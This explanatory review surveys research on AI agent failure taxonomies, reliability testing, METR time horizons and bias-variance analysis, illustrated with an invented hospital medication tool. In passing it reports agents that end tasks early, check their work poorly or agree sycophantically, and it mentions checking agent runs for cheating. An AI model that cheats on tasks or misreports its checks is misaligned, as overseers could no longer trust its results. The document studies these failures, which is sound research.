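| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Ends the task too early | 6.2% |
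| | Checks the result only partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checks the result incorrectly | 9.1% |

In one example of poor checking, ChatDev's agents wrote a chess program and confirmed that the code compiled, but did not test it against the rules of chess.

Three annotators labelled traces in small batches and refined the definitions between batches, reaching an average kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces. This agreement is high, but the sample is small and may contain few examples of the rarest failure modes. On systems not used to build the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79.

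Cemri and colleagues then used the taxonomy to repair two of the systems. In ChatDev, they rewrote the agents' instructions so that only an agent with a senior role could end a discussion. They separately changed the system's structure so that the agents repeated their reviews until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied or the system reached a limit. They tested AG2 on mathematics problems. There, they added a verification step to the instructions and separately tried a team with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

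| System and test | Tasks solved originally | With new instructions | With new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, writing programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain looks uncertain because it comes from a program-writing test with only 32 tasks, on which ChatDev went from 8 successes to 13. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ranges from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 38. No gain on the other three tests was larger than 5 points.

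Cemri and colleagues accept that these repairs leave many failures in place and call for deeper changes to how such systems are organised. They also argue that better language models alone will not be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. The experiments support part of this argument, since performance rose while the model stayed the same, but they can't show how many of the failures a better model would have avoided. Cemri and colleagues also did not compare their repairs with those of engineers who had read the failed runs without a taxonomy, and who might also have thought of adding a check.

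### Other catalogues of agent failures

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu et al., 2025) examined 150 failed attempts by AI tools to fix reported bugs in real software and sorted them into 25 subcategories. Tools that follow a fixed sequence of steps failed differently from agents that choose their next step. Most of the agents' failures came from flawed reasoning or getting stuck.

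In December 2025, Roig published *How Do LLMs Fail in Agentic Scenarios?*, an analysis of 900 traces from three language models working with files, text and databases. He describes four recurring failures: acting before checking the facts, substituting something else when a requested item is missing, being misled by irrelevant material, and breaking down under heavier workloads.

Li and colleagues covered a wider range of failures by collecting written accounts instead of running systems themselves. They took 397 failure records from research literature and 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Their GitHub searches returned 5,313 distinct reports and proposed code changes, of which 467 contained at least one usable failure. Their taxonomy has 65 types of failure. The most common type in the GitHub records, at 26.3%, is the failure of an outside service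 or tool that the agent depends on.

### When a catalogue is complete

A larger sample should reveal more kinds of failure, but each extra recorded run is likely to add less than the one before. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in agents that debate a question. In most of the tests, three to seven agents answered separately, read one another's answers and revised their own over up to five rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The paper based its taxonomy on the 3,211 failed runs that lasted more than one round.

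The taxonomy has six broad categories and 26 finer ones. Pitre and colleagues then drew random samples of different sizes to see how many of the 26 each would have revealed:

| Failed runs sampled | Fine categories recovered |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Fifty runs were enough to recover all six broad categories of debate failure, but a team that stopped there would miss an average of five fine categories. One fine category, misreading a tool's output, occurred in only 14 of the 3,211 runs, so a random sample of 50 has about a 20% chance of including even one example.

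In general, if a failure mode occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the hospital's agent writes a dose in the wrong unit once in every 10,000 lists. Researchers would have an 18% chance of finding an example if they read 2,000 randomly chosen traces, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Serious failures are often rare, partly because developers fix the common ones and hospitals are unlikely to keep a tool that often endangers patients. Random sampling therefore tends to find trivial problems first. The hospital could find dangerous errors sooner by reading every trace that involves a high-risk drug, but that sample would not give the overall error rate.

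The 100% in the last row means only that the full set of runs contained every category that Pitre and colleagues derived from that same set, which would be true of any sample. A standard statistical estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of what is still missing by dividing the number of categories seen in exactly one run by the number of runs. Only sycophancy, or agreeing with others instead of thinking independently, appeared in a single run, so the estimate is about one new category per 3,200 further runs. But Pitre and colleagues used a language model to consolidate their categories and told it to drop tiny, one-off labels. The estimate depends on those labels, so the true rate could be much higher.

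They provide better evidence from 200 failed runs that people described without seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors these people noticed, 93.4% fitted one of the fine categories and 98.1% fitted a broad one. Li and colleagues tested whether their list was complete by fixing its 65 types and then collecting 69 failure records from studies published later. All but one, "context collapse", fitted. The records came from research papers, however, so the test gives little evidence about failures that researchers have not written about. Li and colleagues do not claim that future systems will fail only in ways already on their list.

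### Symptoms and causes

A category can describe what an observer saw without explaining why it happened. Li and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call. It looks much the same to a user whether the agent invented an invalid argument, the outside service was down, or the service returned a garbled reply that the agent failed to check.

Li and colleagues record what was responsible for each failure separately from the type of failure. Among 771 GitHub failures that occurred while an agent was carrying out an action, they attribute 61% to outside conditions and 39% to the agent. They inspected 50 of these cases and found a visible fix in 17, of which ten were outside problems and seven were agent problems. Programmers had fixed all ten outside problems without changing the agent, and had changed the agent in four of the other seven cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that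 the distinction helps engineers look for a fix in the right part of the system.

Some categories come close to restating the outcome. Pitre and colleagues found recovery failures in 94.9% of their failed debates, and define such a failure as a group not detecting, repairing or preserving the better-supported answer. Almost any debate that ends with the wrong answer will fit that definition. The percentage means little without a comparison with successful debates, which Pitre and colleagues also made:

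| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Any recovery failure | 37% | 94% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |

Overall, 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, so counting them only in failed debates would have made them look more important than they were. Cemri and colleagues also found failures in runs that succeeded. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST's categories to other agents. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

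Pitre and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison. They asked the language model to explain a failure when it labelled failed debates, but did not tell it the outcome when it labelled successful ones. This difference may have led it to report more serious errors in the failed group and more minor ones in the successful group, so they draw conclusions only from large gaps between the groups.

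The researchers also tested causes directly by changing one part of a system while keeping the questions the same. Giving the agents access to relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Early agreement appeared in 59.6% of failed debates, so an engineer who had only the catalogue might have reorganised the discussion. Giving the agents better evidence would have worked better on these questions, and it also made early agreement less common.

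### Different ways to divide the same failures

A ranking of failure modes depends on how researchers divide failures into modes. In MAST, the most common mode is repeating steps, at 15.7%. Incomplete checking and incorrect checking are separate modes that together account for 17.3%, so poor checking would have ranked first if Cemri and colleagues had treated them as one mode.

Taxonomies also differ in which failures they can describe. Li and colleagues matched their types with MAST's and found that 63% of their GitHub failures belonged to types with no MAST equivalent. When they examined 50 of the failures individually, they judged that 39 did not fit any MAST type, compared with 33 based on the matched types. Matching category names therefore gives only a rough comparison. Li and colleagues do not take the result as proof that their taxonomy is better, because they aimed to cover software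 tools and outside services, whereas MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together.

Even among multi-agent systems, MAST's categories do not always apply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST modes, including repeating steps, the most common in MAST, do not arise there because they presuppose a shared process. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents making a forecast settled on a midpoint between their estimates, and this behavior did not clearly match any single MAST mode.

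### Samples and missing totals

The failures in each catalogue also depend on the tasks and models studied. Cemri and colleagues used benchmark tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, and many of their runs used older models such as GPT-4o. Pitre and colleagues used mostly exam-style questions and coding exercises. They note that their catalogue may miss failures in long projects where agents work mainly through files, memory and tools.

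GitHub reports come from real use, but they include only problems that somebody noticed and reported. Li and colleagues classed only 0.7% of the GitHub failures as planning failures, compared with 8.1% of those in the research literature. Failures involving outside services and tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures and 2.8% of those in the literature. A programmer can easily see that a service has returned an error, while a poor plan may produce a mediocre result that nobody reports. Li and colleagues checked that a few large software projects did not cause the broader contrast between the two sources. They still do not treat the percentages as estimates of how common each failure is in practice, because they cannot tell whether the sources differ in which failures happened or in which ones people recorded.

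Nobody can turn the 315 GitHub failures of outside services into a rate without an exposure count. MAST's percentages are shares of failures, and a mode's share can rise because engineers have fixed something else. If the hospital's agent makes 40 omissions and 10 dose errors, dose errors are 20% of the total. If engineers then fix 30 of the omissions, dose errors become 50%, although patients are no more likely to get a wrong dose than before.

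Pitre and colleagues counted all their runs, and 48.5% of them failed. That figure depends on which questions they chose. Their agents answered up to 78% of the questions in one set correctly when they had access to documents, but succeeded on 5% to 17% of the hardest programming tasks.

### Language models as annotators

People cannot read thousands of long traces quickly, so most of these researchers used language models for some of the labelling. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model their definitions and some examples, and its labels agreed with human experts' labels at a kappa of 0.77. Li and colleagues used a model to review all their cases and report its agreement with a person separately from the agreement between two people.

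When Pitre and colleagues gave models whole debates and asked them to label the failures, the models did poorly, especially on the fine categories. Results improved when a model first summarised each failure and recorded the supporting evidence, then assigned labels in a separate step. This procedure scored 0.84 out of 1 on the fine categories against agreed human labels, using a measure that penalises both missed and false labels.

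A single model's labels may also be inconsistent. Pitre and colleagues had a model label the same debates twice for early agreement, using almost identical definitions, and the two sets of labels matched in 81.2% of cases (a kappa of 0.62). In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, three models assessed the same final responses using the same definitions of failure and sometimes gave different causes. They were given each response and the correct answer but not the steps that led to the response, so they could miss a failure such as a run that never finished properly.

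Pitre and colleagues accept that a model may introduce its own bias when it both proposes the categories and applies them. They allowed the model to leave a case unlabelled and kept the evidence for every label so that others can check it. They also compared the model's labels with human labels on 200 of the 3,211 runs. That is enough to test the common categories, but it can show almost nothing about sycophancy, which has only one case in the whole collection.

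## Measuring where a system works and where it stops working

A failure catalogue lists what went wrong in past runs. A hospital deciding which medication lists it can leave to its tool also needs to know how the failure rate varies between kinds of patients, and where it becomes too high. To find out, testers vary the conditions and count the failures under each. The hospital and its figures are again invented.

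### Performance envelopes and operational design domains

Let *c* be a combination of conditions, such as a patient who has kidney disease and takes 12 drugs, and let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the tool gets such a patient's list wrong. For a chosen limit *L*, the performance envelope is the set

*E* = {*c* : *p*(*c*) < *L*}

The envelope depends on the limit as much as on the tool. At the 2% limit used earlier, the hospital's envelope contains every patient without kidney disease. The tool fails for about 1.1% of these patients, so a 1% limit would empty the envelope. The envelope also depends on which conditions the testers record, because *p*(*c*) averages over everything *c* leaves out.

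A developer declares an operational design domain instead of measuring it, so the domain may not match the envelope. The developer of a driverless taxi might declare that it works on mapped city streets, below a certain speed and without snow. The supplier of the medication tool might declare that it is meant for adults who take no more than 20 drugs. Because that declaration leaves out kidney function, patients with kidney disease fall inside the domain but outside the envelope, and staff will rely on the tool for patients it fails. If the tool also works well for children but the supplier has not declared it, the mismatch does less harm, because the hospital loses some convenience.

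A domain is only useful if somebody can check its conditions when the system is used. Hospital software can count a patient's drugs before the tool starts, but it can't check whether the record is complete, so limiting the domain to "patients with complete records" wouldn't protect anyone.

Developers of general-purpose language models usually declare no such domain. One model may translate a letter, write a program and answer a question about a rash, and its users set the conditions in free text, so nobody can list them in advance. Usage policies do not show where a model works well, since it may be very good at a forbidden use and poor at a permitted one. A company that builds a narrower product on the model can declare a domain for that product. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a less capable system can be highly reliable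 within its envelope, so the company may not need the strongest model.

### The cost of a complete map

To map an envelope, testers choose the conditions they think matter and pick several levels of each. They run the system many times at every combination of levels, estimate the failure rate for each combination, and mark where the rate crosses the limit.

Suppose the hospital chooses six conditions: age, kidney function, number of drugs, length of the record, length of stay and number of treatment changes. With five levels of each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At 300 trials per combination, the hospital needs 4,687,500 draft lists. A pharmacist who took five minutes to check each one would need about 390,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work.

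Three hundred trials per combination may sound excessive, but they support only a modest claim. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a tool makes no errors on *n* test lists, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. After 300 lists without an error, the tool could still fail on about 1% of lists. One error in 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

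This kind of testing cannot establish very low limits on failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming it would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate such figures from the failure rates of parts, using fault trees and similar methods, so the results depend on the assumptions behind those calculations.

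The rule of three also requires independent trials. If the hospital ran the tool 300 times on one patient's record, it would learn a lot about how the tool handles that record but very little about how often it fails on other patients.

Testers can run fewer trials if they accept some assumptions. If they assume that failures depend on at most two conditions at a time, they can choose 25 combinations that cover every pairing of levels from any two of the six conditions. At 300 trials each, that takes 7,500 drafts instead of 4.7 million. The hospital would probably find a problem that affects elderly patients with kidney disease, but it could miss one that occurs only when those patients also have a long stay. Testers can also test coarsely at first and then add trials near the apparent boundary. Or they can assume that the failure rate changes smoothly and fit a curve, so that results at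 one level help estimate the rate at others.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses such a curve to map an envelope along one condition, the length of a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the AI takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, so it marks the edge of the envelope for a failure limit of 50%. The 80% time horizon marks the edge for a failure limit of 20%.

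METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks, with six independent runs of each, or about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

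P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls each time the length doubles. At *t* = *h* the logarithm is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 50%.

Two points on the curve are enough to work out the slope. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The calculation has three steps:

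1. The two horizons are log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings apart.
2. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. At 50% the logarithm of the odds is zero. The slope is therefore *β* = 1.386/3.42 = 0.405 per doubling.
3. An eight-hour task (480 minutes) is log₂(480/289) = 0.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, so the logarithm of the odds is −0.405 × 0.73 = −0.30, which is a success rate of 43%.

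The same formula gives the rest of the curve:

| Time a skilled person needs | Implied success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

This curve is shallow. A model with the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of two hours would succeed on only 31% of eight-hour tasks, yet it would be far more reliable on one-hour tasks. The 50% horizon alone doesn't show this difference.

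The curve also cannot show how long a task can be before a system stops being highly reliable. Extending it to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Newer measurements and the limits of the test

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's original set of tasks and have since been superseded. They were also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11% and that for OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55%. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

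The larger set soon became too easy to measure later models reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Testers need both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to find its limit, and this model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

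In November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

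METR's formula also assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose roughly as METR assumes outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also makes the upper rows of the table above suspect. They put success at 95% for 2-minute tasks and 80% for 27-minute tasks, but the two rates may be close together.

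The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating those times as exact. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more certain than the position of any boundary, but a manager deciding today whether to give an agent a four-hour task needs to know the position.

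### Conditions other than length

Much of the variation behind a 50% success rate is between tasks, rather than between attempts at the same task. METR reported that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's original horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some property other than length must separate the tasks it always solved from those it always failed, and an engineer who identified that property could determine much more precisely where the model stops working.

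The point at which a system stops working may depend on the kind of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended METR's time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded on tasks given to them by the company's own researchers, by length and by kind of work. Estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. In a separate breakdown, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished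 models for users. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, so isolating the effect of the kind of work would require success rates for each combination of length and kind.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several ways METR's tasks differ from ordinary work, all of which METR had acknowledged. A computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few limit the resources an agent may use, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far if it means the results are uninformative, since they describe performance under stated conditions, but it is a sound objection to applying the results to other conditions.

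AI agents can perform much worse on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete with 80% success. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths he projected from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

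Part of this gap arises because the two sides measure human time differently. METR's professionals are new to the task, while an expert on the project may be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as shorter inside a company. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three to four times. Naam also projects horizons from a general index of capability, which adds error that direct measurements on the same tasks would avoid.

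### Controlled variation

Conditions in a benchmark and an office differ in several ways at once, so testers can't tell which difference matters. With controlled variation, they change one thing and keep the rest the same. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued for this approach in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, and later summarised the talk in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

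One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping its hoof. An official study judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions and found that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when it could not see the questioner's face. These failures marked the edge of the horse's envelope and revealed that Hans was responding to small changes in the questioner's expression that showed when to stop tapping.

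Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis applied the idea to language models. A 2023 paper had reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. A typical question asks what "pqrs" should change to if "abc" changes to "abd". Lewis and Mitchell asked the same kind of question with altered alphabets, in which some letters were reordered or symbols replaced the letters. In an invented example, *c* and *k* swap places, so the alphabet begins *a, b, k, d, e, f, g, h, i, j, c, l*. If "abk" changes to "abd", then "hij" should change to "hic". People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse with the altered ones. The original test could not have shown this limit because it used only the ordinary alphabet.

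A correct answer can also hide a method that will fail elsewhere. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Mitchell's group used ConceptARC, a simpler collection in which each puzzle is about one basic idea, such as inside and outside. They asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, for the finished grid and the rule in words.

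When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The other rules were wrong, or fitted the examples without using the intended idea. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 stated an incorrect rule that happened to give the right grid. Google's Gemini based its rule on the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours in the text version of the puzzle. A model that relies on these numbers could fail if a tester renumbered the colours.

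Asking a model for its rule only helps if the model used the rule it stated. The models' grids almost always matched their stated rules, even the wrong ones, which is reasonable evidence that the two are connected. The models solved few puzzles when given pictures instead of numbers, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then misjudged the size of the grid, so their low score came partly from trouble reading images.

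These results describe models from 2025 and earlier. Models from 2026 have scored about 98% on the first version of ARC in tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. These scores don't update the 70% figure, which concerns the reasons behind correct answers. To update that figure, researchers would have to ask the newer models for their rules and alter the puzzles again.

### Repeated runs

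Suppose the hospital's tool gets 10% of lists wrong. It might fail for the same 10% of patients every time, or for any patient one time in ten. In the first case, the hospital can look for what those patients have in common and stop using the tool for them. In the second, nothing in a patient's record predicts whether the list will be wrong. Running the tool once per patient gives a 10% error rate in both cases, so the hospital has to run it again on the same records to find out which kind of failure it has.

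Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words.

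Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four of the five agree, and 0.04 if they split three to two. With only five runs, a task that is really a coin toss will score 0.2 on average, because some sets of tosses come out uneven by chance. A score of 0.2 therefore means no consistency at all.

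Consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

The researchers also made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the format of data, and reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. Most models performed well despite the broken tools and new formats, but many were sensitive to the wording. A developer who had tested only for technical faults would have missed this larger weakness. The medication tool, for example, might produce different lists for "list the patient's current drugs" and "what is the patient taking now?"

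An unreliable agent is easier to use if it can warn people when it is likely to be wrong. Recent models became better at matching their stated confidence to their average success rate, but on GAIA they did not clearly improve at giving wrong answers lower confidence. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its users would not know which answers to check.

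The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence estimates, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose faster on both. The study used two benchmarks with one agent design for each, which is a narrow basis for a claim about AI agents in general, and 26 customer service tasks are too few to reveal rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the narrow coverage. They leave safety violations out of the overall score because an average could hide a catastrophic error that occurs in 1% of runs.

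### Random errors and consistent errors

Repeated runs also make it possible to divide a system's error into two parts. *Bias* is the error of its average answer, and *variance* is the spread of its answers around that average. For numerical answers, the mean squared error is

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct dose is 10 mg. One tool writes 12 mg every time. Another writes 8 mg half the time and 12 mg the other half. Both are always off by 2 mg, so both have a mean squared error of 4. The first tool's error is all bias, and the second tool's is all variance.

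In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues used versions of this formula to study how AI models fail. They call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first tool and 1 for the second. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question.

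The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent they were, meaning that a larger share of their error came from variance. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty alone might explain this. Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question and found similar accuracy, but the long attempts were substantially more incoherent. Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy.

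Variance and bias need different remedies. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. The hospital could do something similar by generating three drafts for each patient and keeping any dose that appears in at least two. If the tool wrote a wrong dose at random in 10% of drafts, this would cut the rate to 2.8%. The extra drafts would not help a patient with kidney disease if all three gave the standard dose. Agents that act in the world benefit less from this method because some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be repeated to compare the results.

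Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data on longer tasks support part of this, but they tested models on questions with known answers and note that the training goal was not badly specified. If developers train a system towards the wrong goal, Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate as the system becomes more capable.

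Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects to using the result as a guide for policy. She argues that a model can give consistent answers and pass its standard checks while gradually moving away from reality, which she calls "epistemic drift". Kinne has a commercial interest here, because she founded a business with a method for detecting such drift. Her evidence that drift already happens is also thin. She cites a study of medical AI devices in which 43% of recall events came within a year of authorisation, but early recalls could just as well mean that the devices never worked properly.

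Her objection is weakest where somebody knows the right answer, because a consistent error then shows up as bias. It is much stronger where the answers used for checking are missing or out of date. If a new guideline halves the recommended dose of a heart drug but the hospital's test set still contains the old dose, a tool that writes the old dose in all five runs will score 1 for consistency and show no bias or variance. The hospital would find the error only by having a pharmacist check a fresh sample of lists against the current guideline.

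## How rare systematic failure studies are

How rare systematic failure studies are depends on what one counts. Papers that mention failures are now common in research on language models. Papers with a formal error analysis were uncommon in counts covering 2010 to 2021. AI developers publish little about structured searches for hazards, though some may carry out studies they don't publish.

### Error analyses in papers on text generation

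Van Miltenburg and colleagues planned to write an overview of the errors that text-generating systems make, using papers from the field's specialist conferences. Too few papers described any errors, so they instead counted the ones that did.

The researchers started with all 111 papers from conferences in 2010, 2015 and 2020 and kept the 71 that presented a system producing text. This excluded papers with no output to analyse, such as surveys. For each remaining paper, an annotator recorded whether it mentioned errors in the output and whether it contained a formal error analysis. A second annotator checked every label, and the group discussed any disagreements.

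| Conference year | Suitable papers | Papers mentioning errors | Papers with an error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 0 |
| 2015 | 20 | 4 (20%) | 1 (5%) |
| 2020 | 35 | 19 (54%) | 4 (11%) |

Most of the mentions were general or superficial. For example, a paper on the hospital's medication tool could have counted if it included a remark that the tool sometimes leaves out a drug, even with no details about which drugs or how often.

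The counts of error analyses, four in 2020 and none in 2010, are too small to show that the practice became more common. If it had been equally common in both years, all four would still have fallen among the 2020 papers about one time in five. Gehrmann and colleagues found error analyses in about 23% of papers from conferences held in 2021. That is double the 2020 share, but the 95% confidence interval for the 2020 share (4 of 35 papers) runs from about 5% to 26%, so these two figures are also compatible with no change.

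All of these papers predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the counts are good evidence of the field's past habits but weak evidence about papers written in 2026. They also don't show how many researchers analysed errors privately. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that a team can use error analysis during development to see what mistakes its system is making. If the team left those results out of its paper, it would be counted as having done no error analysis.

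### Papers that discuss limitations

The evidence on how often papers mention failure is more recent. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with almost 250,000 papers from leading conferences and the preprint server arXiv, published between January 2022 and March 2025. A keyword search reduced these to 64,110. A language model then assessed the abstracts and helped to identify 14,648 papers that discuss the limitations of language models.

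By early 2025, papers on the limitations of language models made up more than 30% of all language-model papers. Language-model papers were about 30% of the arXiv papers collected, so limitation papers were roughly 9% of the collection. Language-model papers that mention failures are no longer rare.

Many of these mentions may be brief, however. To check the language model's judgement, four people labelled 445 papers by hand, using titles and abstracts:

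| What the title and abstract contain | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mention of language models | 62 |
| Language models, but no limitations | 106 |
| A brief mention of a limitation | 169 |
| Moderate discussion of one or two limitations | 62 |
| Limitations as a major focus | 37 |
| Nothing but limitations and challenges | 9 |

Of the 445 papers, 277 mention a limitation, but 169 of those do so only briefly, for instance to justify a new method. An abstract that began "Language models often invent facts, so we propose a new way to train them" would belong in this group. Only 46 papers make limitations a major focus.

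In a sample of 445 language-model papers that Kostikova and colleagues chose to test their labelling, 277 (62%) mention limitations and 46 (10%) focus on them. These percentages can't be applied to language-model papers in general, because the sample was balanced between conferences and arXiv and across years. Of the papers that passed the keyword search, 87% came from arXiv and about half dated from 2024.

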